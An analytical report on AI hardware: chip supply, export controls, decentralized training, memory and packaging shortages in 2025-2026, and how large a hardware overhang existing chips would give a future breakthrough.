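Frontier AI doesn't depend on one company's chip designs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, according to Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck*. Peake writes that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Nvidia still accounts for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so losing its chips would be a severe shock, but developers could turn to other chips.

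Moving a model to a different chip takes work, because developers often choose the sizes of its layers, and how to divide it between chips, to suit particular hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without adjustment. Performance also depends on software. AMD's MI355X has more memory than Nvidia's B200, the same memory bandwidth and a slightly higher peak speed on 4-bit numbers, but Patel and colleagues found that its software limited its performance.

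China is a harder test, because US export controls have cut its developers off from many foreign chips and from TSMC's factories. Huawei makes its Ascend accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain. In 2025 it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them and reported using 30% of their peak speed, which is respectable for any chip. So it's possible to train a very large model without Nvidia or TSMC, though it may not be easy. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips the same year, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's chips for inference.

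Quantity is a bigger problem for China. Huawei's chips made up only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute there. Smuggling on this scale suggests that domestic chips are scarce, worse than foreign ones, or both.

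### Chips that run only one model

A few companies have gone much further and built a model's parameters into the chip's circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, which removes the main limit on how fast a model can generate text. The startup Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to Techzine, Taalas's demonstration chip has a quarter as many transistors as a B200 but produces 16,960 tokens per second for one user, compared with 353 on the B200. AMD has since bought Taalas, and Google has been working on a chip, Frozen v2, that builds in parts of the Gemini architecture.

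These chips become outdated quickly because nobody can change the model after manufacture, whereas a GPU can run a new model as soon as someone downloads it. Designing, testing and manufacturing a new chip takes many months and often years, and developers replace their models much faster. Llama 3.1 8B was already weak by the standards of 2024.

Model size is another obstacle. The Taalas chip holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips if the space required grew in proportion. A more advanced manufacturing process would reduce that number, but a company would still have to make a whole set of chips for a model that might be out of date before they arrived.

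The delay could shrink. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to cut chip design time from about 18 months to weeks, though factories would still need time to make the chips. Each chip would also stay useful for longer if models improved more slowly, which Techzine notes could result from laws or an industry decision to slow down.

Even a chip that stayed useful would speed up only part of an agent's work. It would not shorten a half-second wait for a web page, in which the Taalas chip could write almost 8,500 tokens. No frontier model currently needs a chip of this kind, so such specialisation is not a bottleneck. It could ease one if a developer were willing to keep the same model in service for several years.

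### What a gaming card can do

In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the benchmarks used in the comparison.

The card's 32 gigabytes of memory are the main constraint. At 4 bits per parameter, that is enough for at most 64 billion parameters, with no room left for the text the model is working on. The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are far bigger. The lag is shorter when models of any size are included. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

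The gaming-card estimate may be too optimistic for today's models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running AI at home, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. If he's right, models of that quality will take more than 18 months to get from the data centre to a single card.

Either way, a delay of a year or two is short compared with the time needed to build a chip factory. Restricting accelerators therefore can't keep a given level of ability off ordinary hardware for long, at least once someone has released a suitable model. But developers still train these models on clusters of accelerators, so even the models that run on gaming cards depend indirectly on specialised chips.

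### Training over the internet

People who can't get a data centre could try to train a model on many scattered machines, but those machines would have to communicate over much slower connections. During training, each machine works out how the parameters should change, and then all the machines combine their results. Inside a rack, Nvidia's links can send about 900 gigabytes per second from each chip. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second, which is about 120,000 times slower.

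Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long home users would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way. Exchanging the results of each update would take about 8 days, so the roughly 235,000 updates required would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways for participants in a distributed training run to communicate far less. With DiLoCo, a method from Google, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the changes, which cuts communication up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also round off the changes, or send only the biggest ones and save the rest for later.

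Training becomes less efficient as more participants join. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one to produce an equally good model.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, shows how well these methods work together. Its developers compressed the updates more than 146-fold. Each round had about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), so the chips were busy almost 95% of the time. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that the model would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took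 about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

Covenant-72B's training run replaced the data centre with about 20 participants, but each still used eight B200s, which are specialised AI chips. The method requires every participant to hold the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. *Orion-100B*, a post by the rival developer Macrocosmos, puts the cost of taking part at about $50 an hour and says that almost nobody can join on those terms.

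Splitting a model between participants lets smaller machines help train it. Macrocosmos has used distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Researchers have also trained a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, by giving each GPU only some parts of the model to train.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered hardware than pretraining. Much of the work is having the model attempt problems, which machines can do separately, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. For its INTELLECT-2 run, the startup Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. As developers shift more of their compute to reinforcement learning, a larger share of the overall training process could run on scattered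 hardware.

Finding enough participants may be harder than connecting them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, 2% of GPT-6 Astra's total. Bitcoin is a more encouraging example, as its miners have assembled about $30 billion of equipment. Mining chips can't train a neural network, but Epoch AI calculates that the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Miners earn coins for their work, and an AI network would need to offer something as attractive.

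The largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that scattered developers will gather a frontier amount of compute this decade, but thinks today's networks could still grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Rules that rely on monitoring large data centres would then fail to cover models much bigger than any trained over the internet so far.

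## What limits the production of AI chips

Frontier developers still depend on accelerators, so the speed of AI progress may depend on how fast factories can increase production. Turning a blank disc of silicon into a finished accelerator takes about five months, but adding factories and chipmaking machines takes years. A handful of companies own nearly all the suitable ones.

### From lithography machine to data centre

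Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027. That would be about 85 machines in 2027, shared among all the world's makers of leading-edge processors and memory.

Chipmakers use these machines, and many others, to build circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. A wafer spends around three months in the factory. Testing it and cutting it into pieces, called dies, takes another one to four weeks.

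Each wafer produces few accelerators. Suppose a wafer holds about 60 large dies, 70% of them work, and each accelerator needs two. The 42 working dies are enough for 21 accelerators, and if one in twenty fails during assembly, 20 are left to sell.

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack layers of DRAM, the working memory also used in phones and PCs, and test the stacks.

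TSMC then joins the processor and memory using its advanced packaging process, CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage is expensive because both the processor and its memory are lost.

Finished chips still need servers, network equipment, a building and electricity. A large data centre takes more than a year to build, so its owner has to start long before TSMC makes the chips for it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company checks the progress of these sites, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

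### How much of the supply AI already uses

To find out which of these steps limits production, Epoch AI used chip sales by the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) to work out how many components those chips needed.

1. It estimated how many chips of each type the designers sold in each quarter, largely from company revenue.
2. It moved those numbers back by 8 to 10 weeks, to when the factories used the components. It also added chips that factories had made but nobody had yet bought. These included roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H200s at the end of 2025.
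3. It calculated how many wafers, how much packaging and how much memory each chip needed, allowing for chips that fail.
4. It divided the totals by the world's supply.

The last step is hard because suppliers publish little. For processors, Epoch AI estimated production from TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from wafers made with its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the market, the world total was about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI used analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. It measured memory in dollars, using Micron's estimate that the HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

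Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of both the world's HBM and its advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor wafers. Other analysts' figures are similar. For example, the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for packaging, 80 to 85%, mainly because it describes the situation after TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025. The four designers' share by quarter was 99%, 83%, 86% and 84%, and Epoch AI's figure for the whole year is 87%.

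The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of months. For the higher figure, Epoch AI counted packaging capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, because chips sold in 2025 went through packaging about eight weeks earlier. TSMC had less capacity at the start of that period, so the total was about 600,000 wafers, compared with about 640,000 in calendar year 2025. The designers' 87% share of the 640,000 is about 557,000 wafers, which is 93% of 600,000.

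### From packaging to memory

At the end of 2024, the bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. The four designers were using 98% of packaging capacity, and TSMC couldn't package chips fast enough. TSMC then nearly doubled its capacity within a year.

By that time memory was running short. The four designers' share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025. One reason was that new chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100.

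The other reason was the US export controls on HBM that took effect at the end of December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the deadline, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone. Once the controls had shut out most Chinese buyers, the US designers could buy the memory those buyers would have taken. Some of the growth in American chip production in 2025 therefore came from this shift in supply, which can't be repeated on that scale because the four designers now get nearly all the HBM.

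Memory also became the main expense. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up 60% of the 2025 total.

### Late 2026: shortages at almost every step

Memory was still scarce in late 2026. SK Hynix had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity under long-term agreements, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines to equip them.

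Packaging was also in short supply again. In July 2026 Wei said the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology, EMIB-T, because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC. Accelerators also need bigger packages than they used to, so fewer fit on each packaging wafer. TSMC was already making packages five times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and was developing versions nine and fourteen times that area.

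Processor wafers had been easier to get, but they became scarce too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity was short in the third quarter. New accelerators are moving to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete with Apple for wafers. Apple probably used more of them in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. AI agents have also increased demand for CPUs, most of which come from TSMC's advanced factories. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei said in October that supply was still far short of demand. He said he couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

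The shortage reached the makers of chipmaking tools. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October its finance chief described equipment supply as tight, according to 张's account of the earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). The same month ASML warned that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

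A shortage of new lithography machines slows the growth of chip production without stopping it. The machines last for many years, so each year's new machines add to those factories already have. ASML also sells upgrades that let machines already in use process more wafers.

There is much less evidence of a shortage of optical parts, which carry data between servers as light. On the October call, an analyst said in a question that lasers for networks were in tight supply. That is a reason to watch the supply of lasers, but it doesn't show that a shortage delayed any data centres.

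The evidence on electricity is mixed. TSMC sent teams to check construction and power supply at US data centres, and said the results were good. But Ganglani reports that investors' fears of lower AI spending, partly because of bottlenecks in data-centre construction, had helped push SK Hynix's shares down by just over half from their mid-year peak. A lack of power could delay AI even if chip production went perfectly, because finished chips would be left in storage.

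Many inputs to AI chips were in short supply in 2026. Doubling the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not have doubled the number of accelerators, because TSMC had no spare capacity to package them.

### What outbidding the phone makers would achieve

AI designers' 12% share of leading-edge wafers seems to leave plenty of room for growth, since phones, PCs and other products use the remaining 88%. If AI designers bought those wafers too, they would have about eight times as many without anyone building a new factory.

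AI chip designers could probably afford to pay more for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made with the 4-nanometre process costs $18,500. If it yields 20 accelerators, each contains less than $1,000 worth of processor silicon. Even if TSMC charged five times as much, an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars could still be profitable, whereas many phones could not.

But an accelerator also needs packaging and memory. The table shows how much the four designers could gain by taking everyone else's share of each component.

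| Component | Share used by the four AI designers | Largest possible increase from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processor wafers (2025) | 12% | 8.3-fold |
| Advanced packaging (last quarter of 2025) | 84% | 1.19-fold |
| High-bandwidth memory (last quarter of 2025) | 97% | 1.03-fold |

With the same chip designs and no additional memory, output could rise by only 3%. The rest of the extra wafers would become processors without memory. Even 3% is uncertain, because the remaining share includes estimation errors as well as other companies' purchases.

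The same supply of memory could go into more chips if designers put less on each one. The 288 gigabytes on one B300 would be enough for three H100s. But accelerators with less memory are worse at running large models, which is why designers have been adding more.

TSMC might also refuse to let AI companies outbid everyone else. Wei said that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. He joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. TSMC divides scarce wafers partly by negotiation, and it has reasons to keep phone makers as customers, since they will still need chips if the AI boom ends.

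The eightfold figure is also for 2025, and the potential gain shrinks as AI takes more of the supply. If AI's share were 25%, the gain would be fourfold.

### Memory diverted from phones and PCs

The 3% limit on memory is based on a fixed supply of HBM, but memory makers can produce more HBM by cutting production of ordinary DRAM. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* finds that all three makers openly favour HBM, and that SK Hynix has shifted most strongly from other DRAM to HBM.

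Each extra gigabyte of HBM for an AI accelerator takes more than a gigabyte of memory away from phones and PCs. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies, and the stacks need extra processing and testing, so it takes far more wafers to make the same amount of memory, as an executive of the research firm TechInsights explained to 박 (2026) in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*.

Consumers felt the effects in 2026. By April the price of some Samsung memory chips had risen by up to 60%, according to IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* (2026). The market research firm IDC later reported that DRAM prices had doubled or tripled. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) found that graphics cards had also risen sharply in price as DRAM became scarcer. The same shortage therefore raised prices for anyone who turned to gaming cards to run models because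 accelerators were scarce.

Memory makers say they are giving HBM priority, and the price increases are what you would expect if they were. But the increases alone don't prove that factories moved capacity to HBM, because AI data centres also buy huge amounts of ordinary server memory, which would raise prices even if HBM production stayed the same. Both the shift to HBM and the demand for server memory move memory from consumer products to AI.

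Expensive memory could also free up processor wafers, because phone makers that can't afford memory will sell fewer phones and need fewer processors. TSMC reported weakness in price-sensitive consumer products, but this hasn't led to a steady fall in demand for phone chips so far. Its smartphone revenue dropped 4% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose 10% in the third.

The Chinese company CXMT is expanding its production of ordinary DRAM, and TechInsights expects this to push Samsung and SK Hynix further towards HBM and other more profitable products. Chinese factories could therefore indirectly increase the supply of memory for American accelerators, despite the export controls.

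### Months, years and decades of lead time

Within months, companies can change prices and reallocate existing supply. Nvidia raised its share of the world's high-bandwidth memory from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the market only doubled. TSMC can shift some production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. AI developers as a whole benefit from such changes only while there is still supply to divert from other industries.

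Over one to two years, suppliers can add some capacity, most clearly in packaging. Analysts estimated that TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and perhaps 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips. Memory makers can convert their production lines too, but this may be slow. Mike Howard, who follows memory markets at TechInsights, says such conversions take years, as do new tools and new factories.

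A new factory takes longer. Wei says a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build one and another one to two years to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. TechInsights puts the time for a memory factory at more than three years. If the factory uses a new generation of technology, getting from development to large-scale production now takes five to seven years.

Money doesn't shorten these times much, and buildings and machines are useful only to people who know how to get working chips out of them. Wei said there was no shortcut when asked about TeraFab, Elon Musk's project to build his own chip factories. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use TeraFab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate the factory.

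These delays matter most when demand for chips rises unexpectedly. Suppose a developer discovers at the start of 2027 how to make AI far more capable, and immediately wants ten times as many chips. New factories ordered in response would start mass production around 2030 at the earliest. Until then, the developer would depend on chips taken from other users and on factories that companies had already decided to build.

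Those factories will add a great deal of capacity, however. TSMC has nearly 20 under construction. It expects to open 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and others in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. It also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Each wafer of newer chips also provides more computing power, so total computing power can grow faster than the number of wafers. Long lead times make it hard to speed up the growth of chip supply on short notice, but the growth already planned is fast by the standards of most industries.

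### Will high prices end the shortage?

High prices give memory makers an unusually strong reason to produce more. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about $62 billion on revenue of $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It planned to spend at least $30 billion on capacity that year, up from $23 billion in 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix also plan to build four memory factories in south-western South Korea for 800 trillion won, or roughly $600 billion. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* says Micron and others expect new factories to come online by 2027 or 2028.

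Buyers still can't get enough memory, but so much investment could leave its makers with too much once their new factories open. The industry has often gone from shortage to glut because companies expand when prices are high and the new factories all open later. By July 2026 some investors were worried that this would happen again, as Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) makes a similar point.

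Suppliers fear a glut, so they invest cautiously, which prolongs the shortage. SK Hynix's planned spending for all of 2026 was about half its operating profit for a single quarter. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes an industry still wary that overinvestment could cause another collapse.

TSMC has similar worries even though it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Wei said he believed each customer was being truthful about how many chips it needed, but that the combined total was not accurate. If five companies each expect to win the same market, their combined orders will be far too high. TSMC therefore makes its own, more careful estimate. If that estimate is too low, TSMC will have built too few factories to catch up with demand quickly.

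Long-term contracts can reduce the risk, because a supplier that has already sold its future output can build more confidently. ASML (2026) reported in April that such contracts were helping its customers expand faster. But SK Hynix's contracts for more than half of its capacity cover only 2027 and 2028, and a factory it starts now will still need customers in the 2030s.

Memory suppliers mostly predict a long shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix expect it to last for years, partly because memory is getting harder to manufacture (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). SK Hynix's chief executive predicted in July that it would be worst in 2027 and continue through 2030 (TechSpot, 2026, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*). These companies know their own factories best, but they also benefit when buyers expect scarcity and sign long contracts at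 high prices. CSIS, which has less to gain, cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027 in *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

If a glut comes instead, factories would have idle lines and could fill a large order from a developer that suddenly needed more compute in about five months, rather than several years. This would also require spare packaging and processor capacity, and a data centre ready to house the chips.

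## Hardware overhang: computing power waiting for better software

Factories limit how fast the world's stock of chips can grow, but a developer who made a breakthrough would start with the chips that already exist. The size of the hardware overhang, sometimes called a compute overhang, determines whether those chips would be enough for a jump in capability.

### Two meanings of the term

*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the standard definition. There is an overhang if, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware already exists to run many such systems and its owners can switch it to that use. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

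Nick Bostrom helped to make the idea well known. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once someone finds them, AIs could be copied onto all that cheap hardware and soon outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, puts the speed of takeoff in a formula:

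rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given amount of effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, Bostrom thinks hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because the hardware is already there to buy.

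More recent writers often apply the term to training compute instead. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman says there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. Spare training hardware gives developers a better system, rather than the extra copies of an existing one that they get from spare hardware for running AI.

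### Why a later breakthrough could be more abrupt

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used the idea to argue that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden its effects will be. They started from a common prediction of the time: hardware as powerful as a brain would become cheap within decades, and human-level AI would follow within about 20 years. Critics objected that having good hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

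Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, sets out the reasoning:

1. An AI with more hardware can think faster, be bigger or run as more copies, so its effective intelligence depends on how much hardware it gets.
2. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will appear as soon as a leading project can barely afford to run it. There won't be much hardware left for more copies, and growth will then be limited by the supply of new hardware.
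3. If software is what holds AI back, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they will be able to run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately.

Suppose a project has just enough computing power today to run one copy of an AI system, and its computing power triples every year, as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025. The project can start with 243 copies if the software arrives five years late, and about 59,000 if it arrives ten years late.

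Sandberg saw some evidence that software was the limit. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI hadn't improved to match. Some discoveries also have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't do what 1,000 could do in ten. He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. Someone who expects AI to take a long time because the software is difficult should therefore expect a more abrupt change when AI arrives.

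The argument's logic has held up well, but modern AI doesn't fit neatly into either of its two cases. For the hardware-limited case, Sandberg assumed that running the first system would take nearly all the hardware its creators had. But a cluster that has just trained a neural network can run a huge number of copies of it, which creates an overhang even if AI arrives as early as the hardware allows. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that a single training run could therefore take the world from a point where nobody has some ability to one where anyone with the model's parameters can run many copies.

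A participant in Grace's reading group raised a different problem. If hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, developers would probably use a lot of it before they reached human-level AI. They would then reach that level earlier, with clumsy, expensive software and less spare hardware. This is roughly what AI companies have done since 2020. Another participant replied that the right method might be so different from existing ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but admitted that this doesn't explain why there should be such a break. Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which a new brain-like method overtakes language models, depends on a break of this kind.

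### Idle chips, busy chips and unspent money

The hardware for a sudden expansion could come from idle chips, chips diverted from other uses, or new purchases. A chip shortage affects these three sources very differently.

Few working chips stand idle during a shortage. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks as idle compute. These make up 7% of the total in their illustrative breakdown of an AI company's compute, so using all of it would add less than 8% to the compute already in use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes in March 2026. Anthropic made sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours, which suggests it had no spare compute then. More compute may be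 idle at night, although a developer can use it for experiments.

A much larger number of chips are idle because they are on their way to a data centre. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. Installing the other 4 to 8 million would increase the running stock by between a quarter and two thirds, but their buyers were already installing them as fast as they could. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

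Chips already in use are the largest reserve of computing power, and a chip shortage doesn't reduce it. Companies use these chips to run chatbots, recommend videos, generate images and study proteins, but most of the chips could run a new kind of AI instead. A developer can switch its own chips quickly, but it has to persuade other owners to give theirs up. The main obstacle is that the current uses are valuable. For example, Meta used about half of its AI compute for recommendation systems, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. These systems keep people on Facebook and Instagram and may be worth tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

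Running an AI that could do a skilled person's job would be worth more than most of these uses. If the AI needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, one H100 at full speed could run it around the clock, and the chip costs less than many engineers earn in a year. The AI's developer could outbid almost anyone for chips that weren't tied up in a long contract.

A developer with money can acquire other people's chips within months, but producing additional chips takes years. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times found that investors could in theory pay for several orders of magnitude more compute. They prefer to invest in steps so they can see what each generation of AI earns before paying for the next.

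Funding is also less certain than it was. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, and was using up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the advisory firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A market crash in November 2026 wiped out about $3 trillion in value. An obvious breakthrough would probably bring investors back, but their money would go to the same few chip factories.

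### Who uses the world's AI compute

How much compute a developer could take over depends on how much it already has. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute, owned or rented, the five best-equipped developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its data centres |
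| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | a large Amazon site, and a rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | two data centres in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | together roughly 15% of the world total | the parent companies' chips, about half of them assigned to these labs |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of running compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5%. With the two labs at Google and Meta included, the total is probably under half, as stated earlier.

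The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because Epoch AI got a similar number by a different method, using reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It could still be up to 30% too high if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes power for cooling and other non-computing equipment. The evidence for Anthropic is mixed. The 1.4 gigawatt figure comes from an internal OpenAI memo and would give Anthropic about 70% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

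Google and Meta are the hardest to estimate because neither publishes how much of its compute goes to its frontier lab. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Gemini models for companies. If both labs got nearly all of their parents' compute, the five developers would have had more than half of the world's total.

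These shares limit how far a developer could expand by taking over existing chips. OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the running total, so obtaining every working AI chip in the world would have increased its compute only 7- to 10-fold. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4-fold a year, so this is roughly a year and a half of normal growth, though it would still be a big jump if it happened in a month. The five developers together could only have slightly more than doubled their compute.

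The reserve is also shrinking. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely reason GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May. It warns that the reserve could run out within a few years. It could happen sooner than in the earlier two-company example if the other leading developers also grew quickly. If the five leading developers together started with 45% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have all of it in less than three years.

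In practice they won't get all of it, since other users have long contracts and good reasons to keep their chips. But the trend matters for Shulman and Sandberg's argument. If a breakthrough came in the early 2030s rather than in 2026, there would be far more chips in the world, but the developer that made it might already be using a large share of them. It could run many copies of the new system by taking chips away from its own customers, but there would be fewer outside chips to take over.

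### How many copies the existing chips could run

Twenty million H100-equivalents have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the computing power one human-level system needs gives the number of copies the chips could run. The table uses the low, middle and high values of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The last column gives a more cautious count for OpenAI alone, assuming the chips reach 10% of their peak speed.

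| Needed to run one copy (FLOP/s) | All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, at peak speed | OpenAI's chips, at 10% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion copies | 17 million copies |
| 10^15 | 20 million copies | 170,000 copies |
| 10^17 | 200,000 copies | 1,700 copies |

Muehlhauser and Bostrom predicted that AIs would soon outnumber people, which would take more than 8 billion copies. Even on the lowest estimate of the computing power each copy needs, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run only a quarter of that number. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it could run that many copies by early 2027 on the lowest estimate, but not until 2031 on the middle one.

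Counts like these leave out several things that would reduce the number of copies. Up to two fifths of the chips sold weren't running yet. Others would still be needed for their current uses, because hospitals and banks wouldn't stop using AI overnight. Limited memory could reduce the number much further, as in the earlier estimate of only 20,000 copies.

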